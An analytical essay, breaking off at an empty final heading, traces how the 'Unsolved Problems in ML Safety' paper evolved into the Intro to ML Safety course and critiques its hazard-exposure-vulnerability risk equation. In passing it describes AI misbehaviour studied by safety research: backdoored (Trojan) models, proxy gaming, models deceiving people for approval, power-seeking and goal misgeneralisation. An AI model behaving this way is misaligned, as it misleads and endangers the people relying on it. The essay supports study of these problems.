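# From the Unsolved Problems in ML Safety paper to the Intro to ML Safety course

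## The 2021 paper and the 2022 course

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that a programmer writes. ML safety research tries to keep such programs from doing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed what they saw as the field's open problems and sorted them into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (called external safety in the paper's early versions). Eleven months later, in August 2022, the Center for AI Safety, directed by the paper's first author, Dan Hendrycks, announced Introduction to ML Safety, a public online course on the same four areas. Hendrycks, who designed the course, added a block on hazard analysis before the four areas and a block after them on existential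 risk, meaning any risk that could permanently curtail humanity's future. He also moved some problems from one area to another, added several and dropped at least one.

### The four areas

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working under attack or in unusual and extreme conditions. A robust self-driving car, for example, handles unusual stop signs as well as ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues list signs that are tilted, half hidden, on someone's shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case the car should ignore them.

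Monitoring covers the tools people use to find hazards, inspect models and decide when to trust them. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a face-recognition lock on a building that an attacker has secretly trained to admit anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses. Detecting this fault is a monitoring problem, and routine use is unlikely to reveal it because the lock works properly in almost every other situation.

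Alignment concerns the goals a model pursues. In the paper it means building models that represent human values and optimise them safely, while in the course it means reducing the hazards that come from models pursuing the wrong goals. A model can go wrong when its designers give it a convenient stand-in for what they want, just as a student who picks easy classes to raise a grade average improves the measure but misses the education it was supposed to reflect.

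Systemic safety is about the wider setting in which people handle AI systems, including the security of the computers that run them and the judgment of the institutions in charge. A delivery robot with sound goals and reliable sensors is still dangerous if a thief can take control of it through a flaw in its ordinary software. Researchers in this area mostly apply ML to such problems, for example to patch insecure code or to forecast political events for people who have to make decisions in a crisis. Hendrycks left this area out of his summary, which previews only part of the paper.

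*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes its four areas as interdependent, and the borders between them are loose. One example it gives is anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. This is a monitoring tool, but it also helps to catch a model gaming its objective (alignment) and to spot suspicious network traffic (systemic safety). A problem can therefore move from one area to another without much change in its content, and several did between 2021 and 2022.

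### The paper

Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini was at Google, and John Schulman was at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems, with four others. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* partly revises that list with five years of hindsight. It adds material that reflects the unexpected abilities very large models had begun to show, and broadens the scope to include the setting in which people deploy such systems.

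Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare, extreme events, such as financial crashes. They concentrate on cases where more capable models can be expected to be less safe, or where the problem seems likely to get harder within the decade. This excludes any fault that ordinary progress in ML would fix without special effort. They also support work on privacy, fairness and AI policy, but don't treat these as separate areas.

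*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues for starting safety research before dangerous systems exist, because design choices become harder to change over time. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense by Frola and Miller, which estimates that about 75 per cent of a system's most critical safety decisions are made early in development. The paper also gives the example of the internet, whose designers built an academic tool with no thought of security, an omission that decades of patches have not made up for. It adds that solutions need time as well as expert review. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

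The paper's second reason is that older engineering practice does not fit ML. A conventional program consists of explicit instructions that an engineer can read, divide into modules and correct line by line. A neural network's behaviour comes from many learned numerical weights. Engineers can test the network only on particular cases, they have trouble tracing an error to any one part, and no short patch will make it error-free. New abilities may also appear as the network grows. Unsolved Problems in ML Safety notes that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and it predicts that software methods will fare no better with ML.

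"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives competition as its last reason. It says that Boeing, trying to keep pace with its competitors, gave the 737 MAX unsafe design features and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators usually act only after such a disaster, too late to prevent it, though they may prevent a repeat. Even then, lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can hold them back.

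These arguments all rest on analogy, and the analogies are somewhat in tension. The 75 per cent figure comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, while the second reason rests on the claim that lessons from older kinds of machine fail to transfer. The two are compatible, because a finding about when decisions get locked in may transfer better than a procedure for testing parts. But "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not show that the finding transfers to ML, where a developer can retrain a model from scratch, an option with no equivalent for a fleet of aircraft. (Hendrycks repeated the figure in 2022, again without evidence from ML.) The Boeing case is good evidence that competitive pressure can defeat safety in a regulated industry, but it is less clear how more research would help there. The paper argues that if researchers have solutions ready, safe design becomes cheaper for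 companies, and regulators can set stricter standards with less intrusion. That seems right as far as it goes, though a company in a hurry may not use even a cheap solution.

The body of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a list of problems, each with a passage headed "Motivation", on why the problem matters, followed by one headed "Directions", on what researchers might do about it in the next few years. The entry on calibration is typical. People who supervise a model need to know when to overrule it, and models tend to be overconfident. If a model is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70 per cent of the occasions when the model predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain. The directions include better calibration on data unlike the training data, confidence estimates for whole written answers, and forecasts that state their conditions in words. Other entries are much more speculative. For work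 on systems that can reason about values, the paper proposes starting with a model that scores well in the philosophy olympiad, a competition for school students.

An appendix to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" grades twelve problems from one dot to three on importance, neglectedness (how little research exists) and tractability (how much progress can be expected). Adversarial robustness, the defence of models against deliberately deceptive inputs, gets one dot for neglectedness because it was already among the ten most researched topics at the leading conferences. Value clarification, which includes the philosophy olympiad, gets three dots for neglectedness and one for tractability. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes the grades as a rough sketch and warns that if everyone followed them, the neglected problems would soon be crowded. Its intended readers could already train a model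 and run an experiment. A newcomer could find a worthwhile project in the catalogue but would have to learn the methods elsewhere.

### The texts in between

Two texts from 2022 appeared between the paper and the course, which draws on both. One is a series of online posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. Its fifth post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), by Hendrycks and a co-author, recast the paper's areas as ways of reducing existential risk, which the paper, written for academic readers, had discussed little. The post also added power-averseness, transparency and cooperative AI to the list of problems. The other text is *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers. It provided a vocabulary of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, listed speculative dangers from advanced AI, and called on safety researchers to avoid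 making models more capable in general.

The post also differs from the paper in form, with eight headings for each problem instead of two. The eight include an estimate of how far work on the problem would speed up AI in general and a list of other people's criticisms of it. Hendrycks does not endorse all the criticisms. One awkward objection to power-averseness, the attempt to build models that avoid gaining more power than they need, is that no military would want such a model without international coordination. The paper has no comparable list of criticisms for its problems.

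The course openly draws on these texts. The Center for AI Safety stated that most of the course's areas also appear in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, and that the closing block follows the posts and the guide. The hazard analysis block builds on another post in the same series, about complex systems. In a later eight-week taught version, students read the 2021 paper in the first week, then the matching parts of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* for robustness, monitoring and alignment. For systemic safety, they were assigned *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* instead.

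### The course

Hendrycks had been working on the course for eight months, with help from Oliver Zhang, Thomas Woodside and several others, when the Center announced it. The course's stated purpose is to introduce people who already know machine learning to the latest directions in empirical safety research and to explain considerations about existential risk. The Center hoped that it would become the default starting point for ML researchers who wanted to work on AI safety, and that university teachers might adopt it.

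The Center saw a need for a new course, although it considered Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that had already introduced hundreds of people to the field, the best conceptual overview available. No course yet focused on experimental work with ML models, and none was structured like a typical university course. Perhaps most important, in the Center's view, most of the existing material assumed readers who were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, an openness that ML researchers might not share.

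The course has seven blocks and 23 lectures, two of which were still to come in August 2022. It also provides slides, readings and notes. Five of the blocks have a written assignment, and the last has a final reflection in which students review the course and evaluate the arguments about AI safety. There are also five programming assignments. One is in the opening review of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Two are in monitoring, where students build detectors for anomalies and for Trojans, hidden behaviours like those in the face-recognition lock. In alignment, students use tools for looking inside models to search for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics. The Center listed no assignment under systemic safety. Anyone without a solid background in ML should first work through roughly half of an introductory course from MIT and most of a computer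 vision course from the University of Michigan, or something equivalent.

The Center called the course a beta version and tested it on students in a summer programme, ML Safety Scholars. Readers of the announcement also sent suggestions. One suggested that the readings on emergent behaviour include a paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reading list of the later eight-week version includes that paper.

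The course leaves out research areas without an empirical ML component, even ones that many people concerned about existential risk consider valuable. Similarly, the lecture on power aversion was late because there was very little experimental work to teach. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" could list a problem if there was a good reason to study it, whereas a lecturer needs methods and results. So a problem's absence from the course is only weak evidence that Hendrycks had come to think it unimportant.

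Lecture titles can also be misleading, because some of the paper's problems are covered in lectures with broader names. The course's *Schedule*, in an edition from about the beginning of 2023, lists value learning, the translation of moral knowledge into action, and value clarification under Machine Ethics. These are three separate problems in the paper.

The table below compares the paper's headings with the lectures announced in August 2022. "Kept" means a problem stayed in its area, even if it was renamed or became part of a broader lecture, and "moved" means it went to another part of the course. "Added" and "dropped" refer to headings and lecture titles, so the course may still touch on a dropped topic elsewhere.

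| Heading in the paper | Lecture in the course | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction | Kept |
| – | Deep Learning Review | Added |
| Analyzing Risks, Hazards, and Impact (appendix) | Risk Decomposition (hazard analysis) | Moved |
| – | Accident Models (hazard analysis) | Added |
| – | Black Swans (hazard analysis) | Added |
| Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness (robustness) | Black Swan Robustness (robustness) | Kept |
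| Adversarial Robustness (robustness) | Adversarial Robustness (robustness) | Kept |
| Identifying Hazards and Malicious Use With Anomaly Detection (monitoring) | Anomaly Detection (monitoring) | Kept |
| Calibration (monitoring) | Interpretable Uncertainty (monitoring) | Kept |
| Making Model Outputs Honest and Truthful (monitoring) | Honest Models (alignment) | Moved |
| – | Transparency (monitoring) | Added |
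| Backdoors (monitoring) | Trojans (monitoring) | Kept |
| Emergent Hazardous Capabilities (monitoring) | Detecting Emergent Behavior (monitoring) | Kept |
| Objectives Can Be Difficult to Specify: value learning (alignment) | Machine Ethics (alignment) | Kept |
| Objectives Can Be Difficult to Optimize: translating values into action (alignment) | Machine Ethics (alignment) | Kept |
| Objective Proxies Can Be Brittle: proxy gaming (alignment) | Detecting Emergent Behavior (monitoring) | Moved |
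| Objective Proxies Can Be Brittle: value clarification (alignment) | Machine Ethics (alignment) | Kept |
| Objective Proxies Can Lead to Unintended Consequences (alignment) | – | Dropped |
| – | Power Aversion, forthcoming (alignment) | Added |
| ML for Cybersecurity (systemic safety) | ML for Cyberdefense (systemic safety) | Kept |
| Improved Epistemics and Decision Making (systemic safety) | ML for Improved Decision-Making (systemic safety) | Kept |
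| – | Cooperative AI (systemic safety) | Added |
| Related Research Agendas | – | Dropped |
| – | X-Risk Overview (existential risk) | Added |
| – | Possible Existential Hazards (existential risk) | Added |
| – | Safety-Capabilities Balance (existential risk) | Added |
| – | Risks from Human-AI Coevolution, forthcoming (existential risk) | Added |
| Conclusion | Review and Conclusion (existential risk) | Kept |

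## The order and names of the areas, version by version

The course teaches the four areas in the paper's order: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Five syllabuses, the earliest from the summer of 2022, use this order. Hendrycks reordered only the material inside the areas. Some of the names changed, however. External safety became systemic safety while the paper was still under revision, alignment became "control" in some of the course's materials, and the block before robustness has had two names. In most of these cases, the problems or lectures under the name stayed much the same.

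### The order of the areas

The earliest syllabus is in *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the curriculum of the summer programme in which the Center for AI Safety tested the course. Students spent five weeks on general machine learning, then took hazard analysis and robustness in week six, monitoring and alignment in week seven, and systemic safety and existential risk in week eight. The sequence is the same in the August 2022 announcement, in the online schedule of early 2023, and in the syllabus of the later eight-week version, which has two weeks on monitoring and one on each of the other areas. An undated README (the file that introduces a software repository) for the Center's *Introduction to ML Safety* also has this sequence, but the README comes from a copy on a third-party site that catalogues scientific software.

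Some short descriptions of the course put alignment second. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, an entry in an online course directory, lists robustness, alignment, monitoring and systemic safety, in that order. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, a notice for a run that began on 12 June, apparently in 2023, uses the same order. This is weak evidence that the teaching changed, because the writers were probably just naming the topics. Another notice, for the spring 2023 run, puts alignment second in its opening description but places monitoring before alignment in its numbered curriculum.

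Neither the paper nor the announcement gives a reason for the order, but it helps readers by introducing robustness and anomaly detection before alignment, where both are used. The paper puts proxy gaming (scoring well on a stand-in measure of a goal while failing the goal itself) under alignment, and most of the remedies come from the two areas before it. When one neural network scores the behaviour of another, training rewards the second for exploiting any errors in the scoring, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the scoring network to be robust against attack. They also propose anomaly detectors to catch models that deceive people to win their approval.

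The course has a similar dependency, because its programming assignment in alignment requires tools for looking inside models, which students first meet under monitoring. A teacher who followed the order in the short descriptions and taught alignment second would have to explain those tools before reaching monitoring.

The order of topics within the areas did change. Under robustness, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers rare accidents before deliberate attacks, while the course begins with attacks. Under systemic safety, the paper puts cybersecurity before decision-making and describes the work on decision-making as speculative, while the course puts the lecture on decision-making first.

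The monitoring topics stayed in almost the same order. Honesty, third of the paper's five monitoring problems, moved to alignment, and a lecture on transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) took its place. The alignment topics changed too much for a comparison of order to be useful, and their order also differs between the course's own texts. Power aversion follows honesty in the August announcement, but value learning follows it in the README. No reason for any of these changes is on record.

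### The five versions of the paper

Hendrycks and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 28 September 2021. They posted new versions on 30 October and 25 December 2021, and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. The three 2021 versions used the name "external safety", which became "systemic safety" in version 4, in April 2022.

The table below gives each abstract's brief explanations of the four areas, along with the matching sentence from the course's README.

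| Text | Robustness | Monitoring | Alignment | Systemic safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2021 | withstanding hazards | identifying hazards | steering ML systems | reducing hazards in deployment (as "External Safety") |
| Version 4, April 2022 | withstanding hazards | identifying hazards | reducing inherent model hazards | reducing systemic hazards |
| Version 5, June 2022 | withstanding hazards | identifying hazards | steering ML systems | reducing deployment hazards |
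| README, undated copy | withstanding hazards | identifying hazards | reducing inherent ML system hazards (as "Control") | reducing systemic hazards |

The move from "external" to "systemic" changed the section's wording but not its two research problems, which were still cybersecurity and decision-making. Version 4 also replaced the early text's reference to the "external context" of ML systems with "larger context". The paper gives no reason for the new name. One possible reason is that "external" fit poorly. Much of the section is about the ordinary software that runs alongside a model, often on the same machine, and a flaw in that software is outside the model but not really outside the system. "Systemic" covers that case better. It also matches the vocabulary of the 2022 post on complex systems that the course draws on, though no text connects the new name to the post.

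The descriptions of this area are less satisfactory than either of its names. The old one refers to hazards in deployment, which means putting a model to use. A self-driving car that misreads a strange stop sign is such a hazard, but the paper treats that case under robustness. "Reducing systemic hazards" avoids the overlap but explains very little to someone who doesn't already know what systemic safety is. Version 5 keeps the new name but returns, almost word for word, to the old description.

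Unsolved Problems in ML Safety also replaced "steering ML systems" with "reducing inherent model hazards" in its description of alignment in April 2022, then restored the original wording in June. The paper therefore doesn't show a steady move from one idea of alignment to another. The four problems under the heading were also the same before and after. Judging by the paper alone, the April wording was an experiment that lasted seven weeks.

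This history explains why the abstract on the paper's arXiv listing differs from the current document, version 5. The listing describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards", while the document describes it as "steering ML systems", which is a quite different definition. arXiv stores the listing's abstract separately from the document, and its wording matches the abstract of version 4. Hendrycks and colleagues most likely revised both in April and only the document in June. Anyone who quotes the abstract from the listing is therefore quoting the April text under the June date.

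### The names in the course

The course adopted the definition of alignment that the paper had just dropped. In August 2022 the Center acknowledged that definitions of alignment vary, defined it as reducing inherent model hazards, and explained that these hazards result from models pursuing the wrong goals. The explanation is needed because a Trojan is also a hazard inside a model, but both the paper and the course put Trojans under monitoring rather than alignment.

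The older definition still appeared on the course's first slide. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an online review, quotes the slide as giving the goal of alignment as models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". Those words come straight from a summary box near the start of the paper, and the slide's lines on robustness, monitoring and systemic safety are close to the captions of the paper's figures. The course thus described alignment in terms of human values on its first slide and in terms of model hazards in its course description. The newer definition came with a different set of topics in the course, but not in the paper.

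The next table lists the names that seven texts from the course use for the block before robustness and for the area between monitoring and systemic safety. The last row is from *Intro to ML Safety Course*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site. The entry includes a partial copy of the course page.

| Course text | Date | Block before robustness | Area after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
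| *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* | Summer 2022 | Hazard Analysis | Alignment |
| Announcement | August 2022 | Hazard Analysis | Alignment |
| Notice for the spring 2023 run | By January 2023 | Hazard Analysis | Alignment |
| Online schedule | About January 2023 | Safety Engineering | Alignment |
| Syllabus of the eight-week version | June 2023 or later | Safety Engineering | Control |
| README (Center for AI Safety, third-party copy) | Undated | Safety Engineering | Control |
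| Course page (Longterm Wiki's copy) | March 2026 | Safety Engineering | Not in the copy |

"Control" seems to be a new name for the alignment material. In the eight-week syllabus, the lectures under that heading are Honest Models and Machine Ethics, both of which the Center had announced under alignment. The assigned reading for the week is the alignment section of *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, and the word "Control" links to an address on the course site that ends in "alignment". Power aversion is missing from the week's lectures, but this probably has nothing to do with the new heading, since the early 2023 schedule still had only slides for it and no recording.

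The README is harder to date. Its summary of the areas nearly matches the paper's April 2022 abstract, but it uses "ML system" instead of "model" and "Control" instead of "Alignment". According to the catalogue entry, the repository was about four years old and had not changed for almost two years, which leaves a wide range of possible dates.

The README's topics look like those of mid-2022. Under "Control" it includes intrasystem goals, the goals that parts of a system acquire when it breaks a large objective into smaller ones. The paper warns that such goals can displace the original objective. The matching lecture in the summer 2022 curriculum is titled "Intrasystem Goals/Power Aversion", and by August only "Power Aversion" remained. But the word "Control" otherwise appears only in a syllabus that cannot be older than June 2023, because it includes a paper from that month. The Center may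 have written the README in 2022 and later changed the heading without revising the list, but this is a guess, and the text is best treated as undated.

No reason for "Control" is on record either. The Center may have wanted to replace a word that had several competing definitions. But "control" suggests restraint imposed on a model from outside, such as an off switch, while the lectures on honesty and ethics are about how the model itself behaves.

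The change from Hazard Analysis to Safety Engineering is the simplest. The block has the same three lectures under both names, Risk Decomposition, Accident Models and Black Swans, although the README lists "A Systems View of Safety" as the middle topic. Both names were in use at the same time. The online schedule and the notice for the spring 2023 run both gave 29 January as the application deadline, but one used Safety Engineering and the other used Hazard Analysis. The Center did not explain this change either. "Safety engineering" is arguably the better title because the block covers how accidents happen as well as what the hazards are, and the phrase was already in the paper's introduction.

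The course page still used the name Safety Engineering on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki copied it. The lectures in the copy have the same titles, numbers and lists of topics as in early 2023. A form for people interested in "the next semester", with no date, has replaced the old application deadline. The copy stops partway through robustness, so it does not show whether the course page now has Alignment or Control further down. The wiki's own summary of the course uses "alignment", but it is a poor guide to the page's headings because it also lists scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) as part of the course, and that is not in any of the lecture titles.

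## Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The course's opening block on hazards begins with a lecture called Risk Decomposition, which breaks risk into parts that people can reduce separately. According to the online *Schedule*, the lecture covers definitions from risk analysis, a "disaster risk equation", the decomposition of the safety areas, and the ability to cope with a disaster. The equation links each of the four safety areas to a part of risk, so it is useful for working out which part a safety measure acts on. But the link is convincing mainly for alignment, and the arguments for robustness and monitoring need some revision.

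### The disaster risk equation

The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability come from the study of floods, earthquakes and similar events. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on the disaster-reduction website PreventionWeb, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure refers to the people, buildings and other assets in places where the hazard may strike. Vulnerability refers to the conditions that make them more susceptible to its effects. On a flood plain, for example, flooding is the hazard, every house is exposed, and a mud-brick house is more vulnerable than one on stilts.

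Hendrycks and Mazeika use the terms in nearly the same way. They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, exposure as the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability as susceptibility to its damaging effects. Because systems can be exposed to hazards, an AI model can be in danger as well as a source of danger. They also distinguish inherent hazards, such as toxic chemicals in a factory, from systemic hazards, which arise from the people and institutions around a system, such as careless management.

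Their equation for the risk from a given hazard is:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means a hazard's severity and prevalence. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". A factory can reduce the risk of a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate the overall risk from several hazards by weighting the risk from each one by its probability.

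The course's version has the same three factors. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* gives it as vulnerability × hazard exposure × hazard, with "probability and severity" in brackets after "hazard". The difference matters only when someone puts in numbers, because including the probability in the hazard term and then weighting by it again would count it twice.

A longer version adds the ability to cope, meaning how well people can deal with an accident and recover from it:

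Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika think the ability to cope matters for AI because people who lose control of a very capable system may have none. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so they describe its risk under this equation as limitlessly great. This isn't much help in practice, because as the ability to cope approaches zero, every existential risk grows without limit, however unlikely it is and even if the hazard is halved. Elsewhere in the same guide they reason from probability instead, using a simple model in which cutting the chance of catastrophe tenfold makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. A researcher could use that model to compare two projects, which the equation doesn't allow when both risks are infinite.

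### A wet floor in numbers

The course uses the risk of injury on a slippery floor as an everyday example. To take invented numbers, suppose a care home corridor is wet for 50 hours a year, and residents walk along it 40 times an hour. One walk in 20 on the wet floor ends in a fall, and one fall in 10 causes an injury.

The hazard is the wet floor, and its size depends on how long the floor stays wet (prevalence) and how slippery it is (severity). The exposure is the number of walks per hour, and the vulnerability is the frailty of the residents. Over the year, residents walk on the wet floor 2,000 times, which leads to 100 falls and 10 injuries. The table shows what happens when the home halves each factor.

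| Change | Wet hours a year | Falls per walk | Walks per hour | Injuries per fall | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 in 20 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Staff mop up sooner (hazard) | 25 | 1 in 20 | 40 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Half the walks take another route (exposure) | 50 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Residents wear hip protectors (vulnerability) | 50 | 1 in 20 | 40 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
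| All three | 25 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1.25 |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, so the home should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. The first measure prevents five injuries a year, the second 2.5 more and the third 1.25 more. The value of a safety measure therefore depends on which others are already in place. Removing any one factor would bring the risk to zero.

The ability to cope, by contrast, affects what happens after an injury. If hiring a nurse doubles the home's ability to cope, there are still 10 injuries a year, but they do only as much lasting harm as five did before.

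All of this assumes the factors are independent. Suppose the corridor gets wet when it rains, and rain also keeps residents indoors, so they walk along the corridor 80 times an hour when it is wet. The yearly average may still be about 40 walks an hour, but someone who used it would predict 10 injuries when the true number is 20.

Changing one factor can also change another. If the home puts up a warning sign and residents take another route on half their walks, multiplying the factors gives five injuries. But the residents who miss the sign may be those with poor eyesight, who are also frailer. If three in 20 of their falls cause an injury, there will be 7.5 injuries instead of five.

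TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a form of the equation that allows for this. Writing H for the hazard, E for exposure and N for the resulting harm, the probability of a given scenario is:

P(H) × P(E given H) × P(N given E and H)

In the chapter's flood example, engineers multiply the probability of high water by the probability that a dike breaks when the water is high, and by the probability of a given number of deaths when both happen. This form is correct whether or not the factors are independent, because each probability takes the earlier events into account. It also needs more information, since the care home would have to know how many people use the corridor in the rain.

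TU Delft adds that people often use the three terms to frame a discussion when a full calculation isn't possible, which is closer to how Hendrycks and Mazeika use them. If "×" only indicates that the factors interact, a correlation between them doesn't refute the equation. But then halving a factor doesn't necessarily halve the risk, and the equation is a list of three places to look for improvements.

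### From the equation to the four areas

Hendrycks and Mazeika go on to match the areas of safety research with the parts of the equation. Their argument, which the course shares, has six premises:

1. The risk from a hazard depends on how severe and common the hazard is, how much contact people or systems have with it, and how easily it damages them.
2. Reducing any of these reduces the risk, if the others stay the same.
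3. Some hazards lie in the model itself, such as harmful goals, dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. Alignment research makes them rarer or less severe, so it reduces hazard.
4. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual events, so it reduces vulnerability.
5. Monitoring research helps people identify hazards, so it reduces exposure.
6. Systemic safety research improves the conditions in which people build and run AI systems, so it reduces all three.

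The conclusion is that the four areas together act on every part of the equation, and that research in any of them reduces risk.

The first two premises are reasonable if read loosely. The third is also plausible, but it covers only inherent hazards. A person who uses AI to do harm is also a hazard, and Hendrycks and Mazeika put malicious uses under systemic safety. "Alignment reduces hazard" is therefore shorthand for "alignment reduces inherent hazards."

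Under the sixth premise, systemic safety has no factor of its own. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the reviewer, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, doubted that it was a separate safeguard. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course and commented on a draft of the review, replied that some of it is, such as work to stop attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. His answer is fair for computer security, but better judgment among leaders is harder to assign to a factor because it could affect any of them or none.

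The argument also doesn't show why there should be four areas. The paper used the same four in 2021, and an equation with three factors would more naturally suggest three. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention another way to divide much of the field, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics. The equation is better evidence that each area is useful than that the list is complete.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe systemic safety as lowering hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but they do not assign the ability to cope to any area. Research on how to recover after an AI system has done damage would reduce risk under their longer equation, but a student could not tell from the mapping which area it belongs to. They could reasonably argue that prevention matters most for existential risks, where recovery may be impossible, but at least some recovery is possible after most accidents.

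The equation is also difficult to apply because the thing in danger changes from one area to the next. A strange stop sign is a hazard to which a self-driving car's model is vulnerable, but a model with harmful goals is itself the hazard, and people are vulnerable to it. Making the car better at reading signs does not protect people from a model with harmful goals. In many cases, then, robustness and alignment reduce two different risks, although in the equation they appear to reduce two factors of the same risk.

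### The paper's looser list

The main text of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* contains no risk equation, although the discussion of hazards in its abstract resembles the later mapping. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list "non-exhaustive" in the conclusion.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argues for working on all four areas because things could still go wrong if only some of the work succeeded. A model that is not aligned with human values may be unsafe in itself. An extreme event could lead even a model with well-chosen objectives to pursue the wrong goal. Attackers could deceive the model or break into the software it runs on, and people would still have to watch for misuse and unexpected abilities.

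This argument doesn't depend on any claim about how the areas combine, so it would still hold if someone found a fifth area or a problem that belongs to two areas at once. The course's equation is more helpful to a student who wants to know what an unfamiliar safety method is for. The student can ask whether the method makes the hazard smaller, keeps people or systems away from it, or limits the damage it does to them. The drawback is that the equation makes the list of areas look as though it follows from a formula.

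### Finding a hazard and avoiding it

The fifth premise is the weakest, and the reviewer identified the problem. In the equation, exposure means contact with a hazard. Monitoring exposes hazards in a different sense, by revealing hidden ones. A wet floor is just as slippery after someone notices it, and noticing it does not by itself reduce the number of people who walk there.

Woodside did not answer this objection directly, but he replied to a related one about whether detection prevents accidents or only reduces their consequences. He wrote that anomaly detection could identify situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. That would reduce exposure in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly claim that anomaly detectors reduce an operator's exposure to hazards and can trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters an unfamiliar situation.

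A person or an automatic safeguard still has to act on the warning. In the reviewer's example, an alarm that detects a wet floor may lead people to walk around it or mop it.

Suppose the care home installs such an alarm. It sounds in 40 of the 50 wet hours, and people then take another route for three-quarters of their usual walks. That leaves 400 walks in the wet hours with an alarm and 400 in those without one, so there are 40 falls and four injuries a year. If everyone ignores the alarm, there are still 10 injuries a year.

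With this step added, the premise holds, but monitoring no longer belongs under exposure alone. Residents who walk around the wet patch reduce exposure, while a cleaner who mops it up reduces the hazard. Similarly, a company that finds a Trojan in a model can reduce exposure by not releasing the model, or try to reduce the hazard by removing the hidden behaviour. Monitoring is better understood as a way to make other measures possible, and its value depends on how people respond.

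Another solution is to make detection a separate factor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which an AI provider scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". Hazards that are easy to detect get lower scores. This avoids stretching the word "exposure", but the provider describes observability as the ability to control or detect an event, which puts two different abilities into one score. A company may detect a dangerous model quickly and still be unable to stop it.

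### Robustness and the severity of harm

The reviewer's second objection concerns robustness. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, higher vulnerability means more severe consequences. The reviewer found it unclear how robustness would make the consequences less severe if it means that a model still works in conditions unlike its training.

Woodside did not reply on this point. The best answer is that Hendrycks and Mazeika define vulnerability as susceptibility to damage, which is broader than severity. A system can be less susceptible because the hazards it meets harm it less often. For example, a car that correctly reads a half-hidden stop sign has met the hazard and come to no harm. In TU Delft's form of the equation, robustness reduces the last term, which is the probability of harm given both the hazard and the exposure.

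The objection still has some merit. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples of reducing vulnerability are protective clothing against chemical leaks, seatbelts against car crashes and encryption against data theft. All three limit the damage after something has gone wrong, which is how the reviewer understood the term. Robustness mostly prevents failures, and it doesn't make the crash any milder when a robust car does misread a sign.

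Another of the reviewer's examples shows that even hazard and vulnerability can be hard to tell apart. Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. One could call the cheese's new position the hazard and the mouse vulnerable to change, which makes the problem one of robustness. Or one could say that the mouse had learned the wrong goal, which makes the goal the hazard and the problem one of alignment.

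The equation cannot settle this, because it applies only after someone has decided what the hazard is. The reviewer complained that the course did not clearly state which hazard ML safety was meant to address, and suggested a misaligned proxy goal. If that is the hazard, linking hazard to alignment makes sense, as the reviewer acknowledged. But the other areas then become ways of dealing with misalignment, which is much narrower than the intended scope of the paper and the course.

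### Probability times severity

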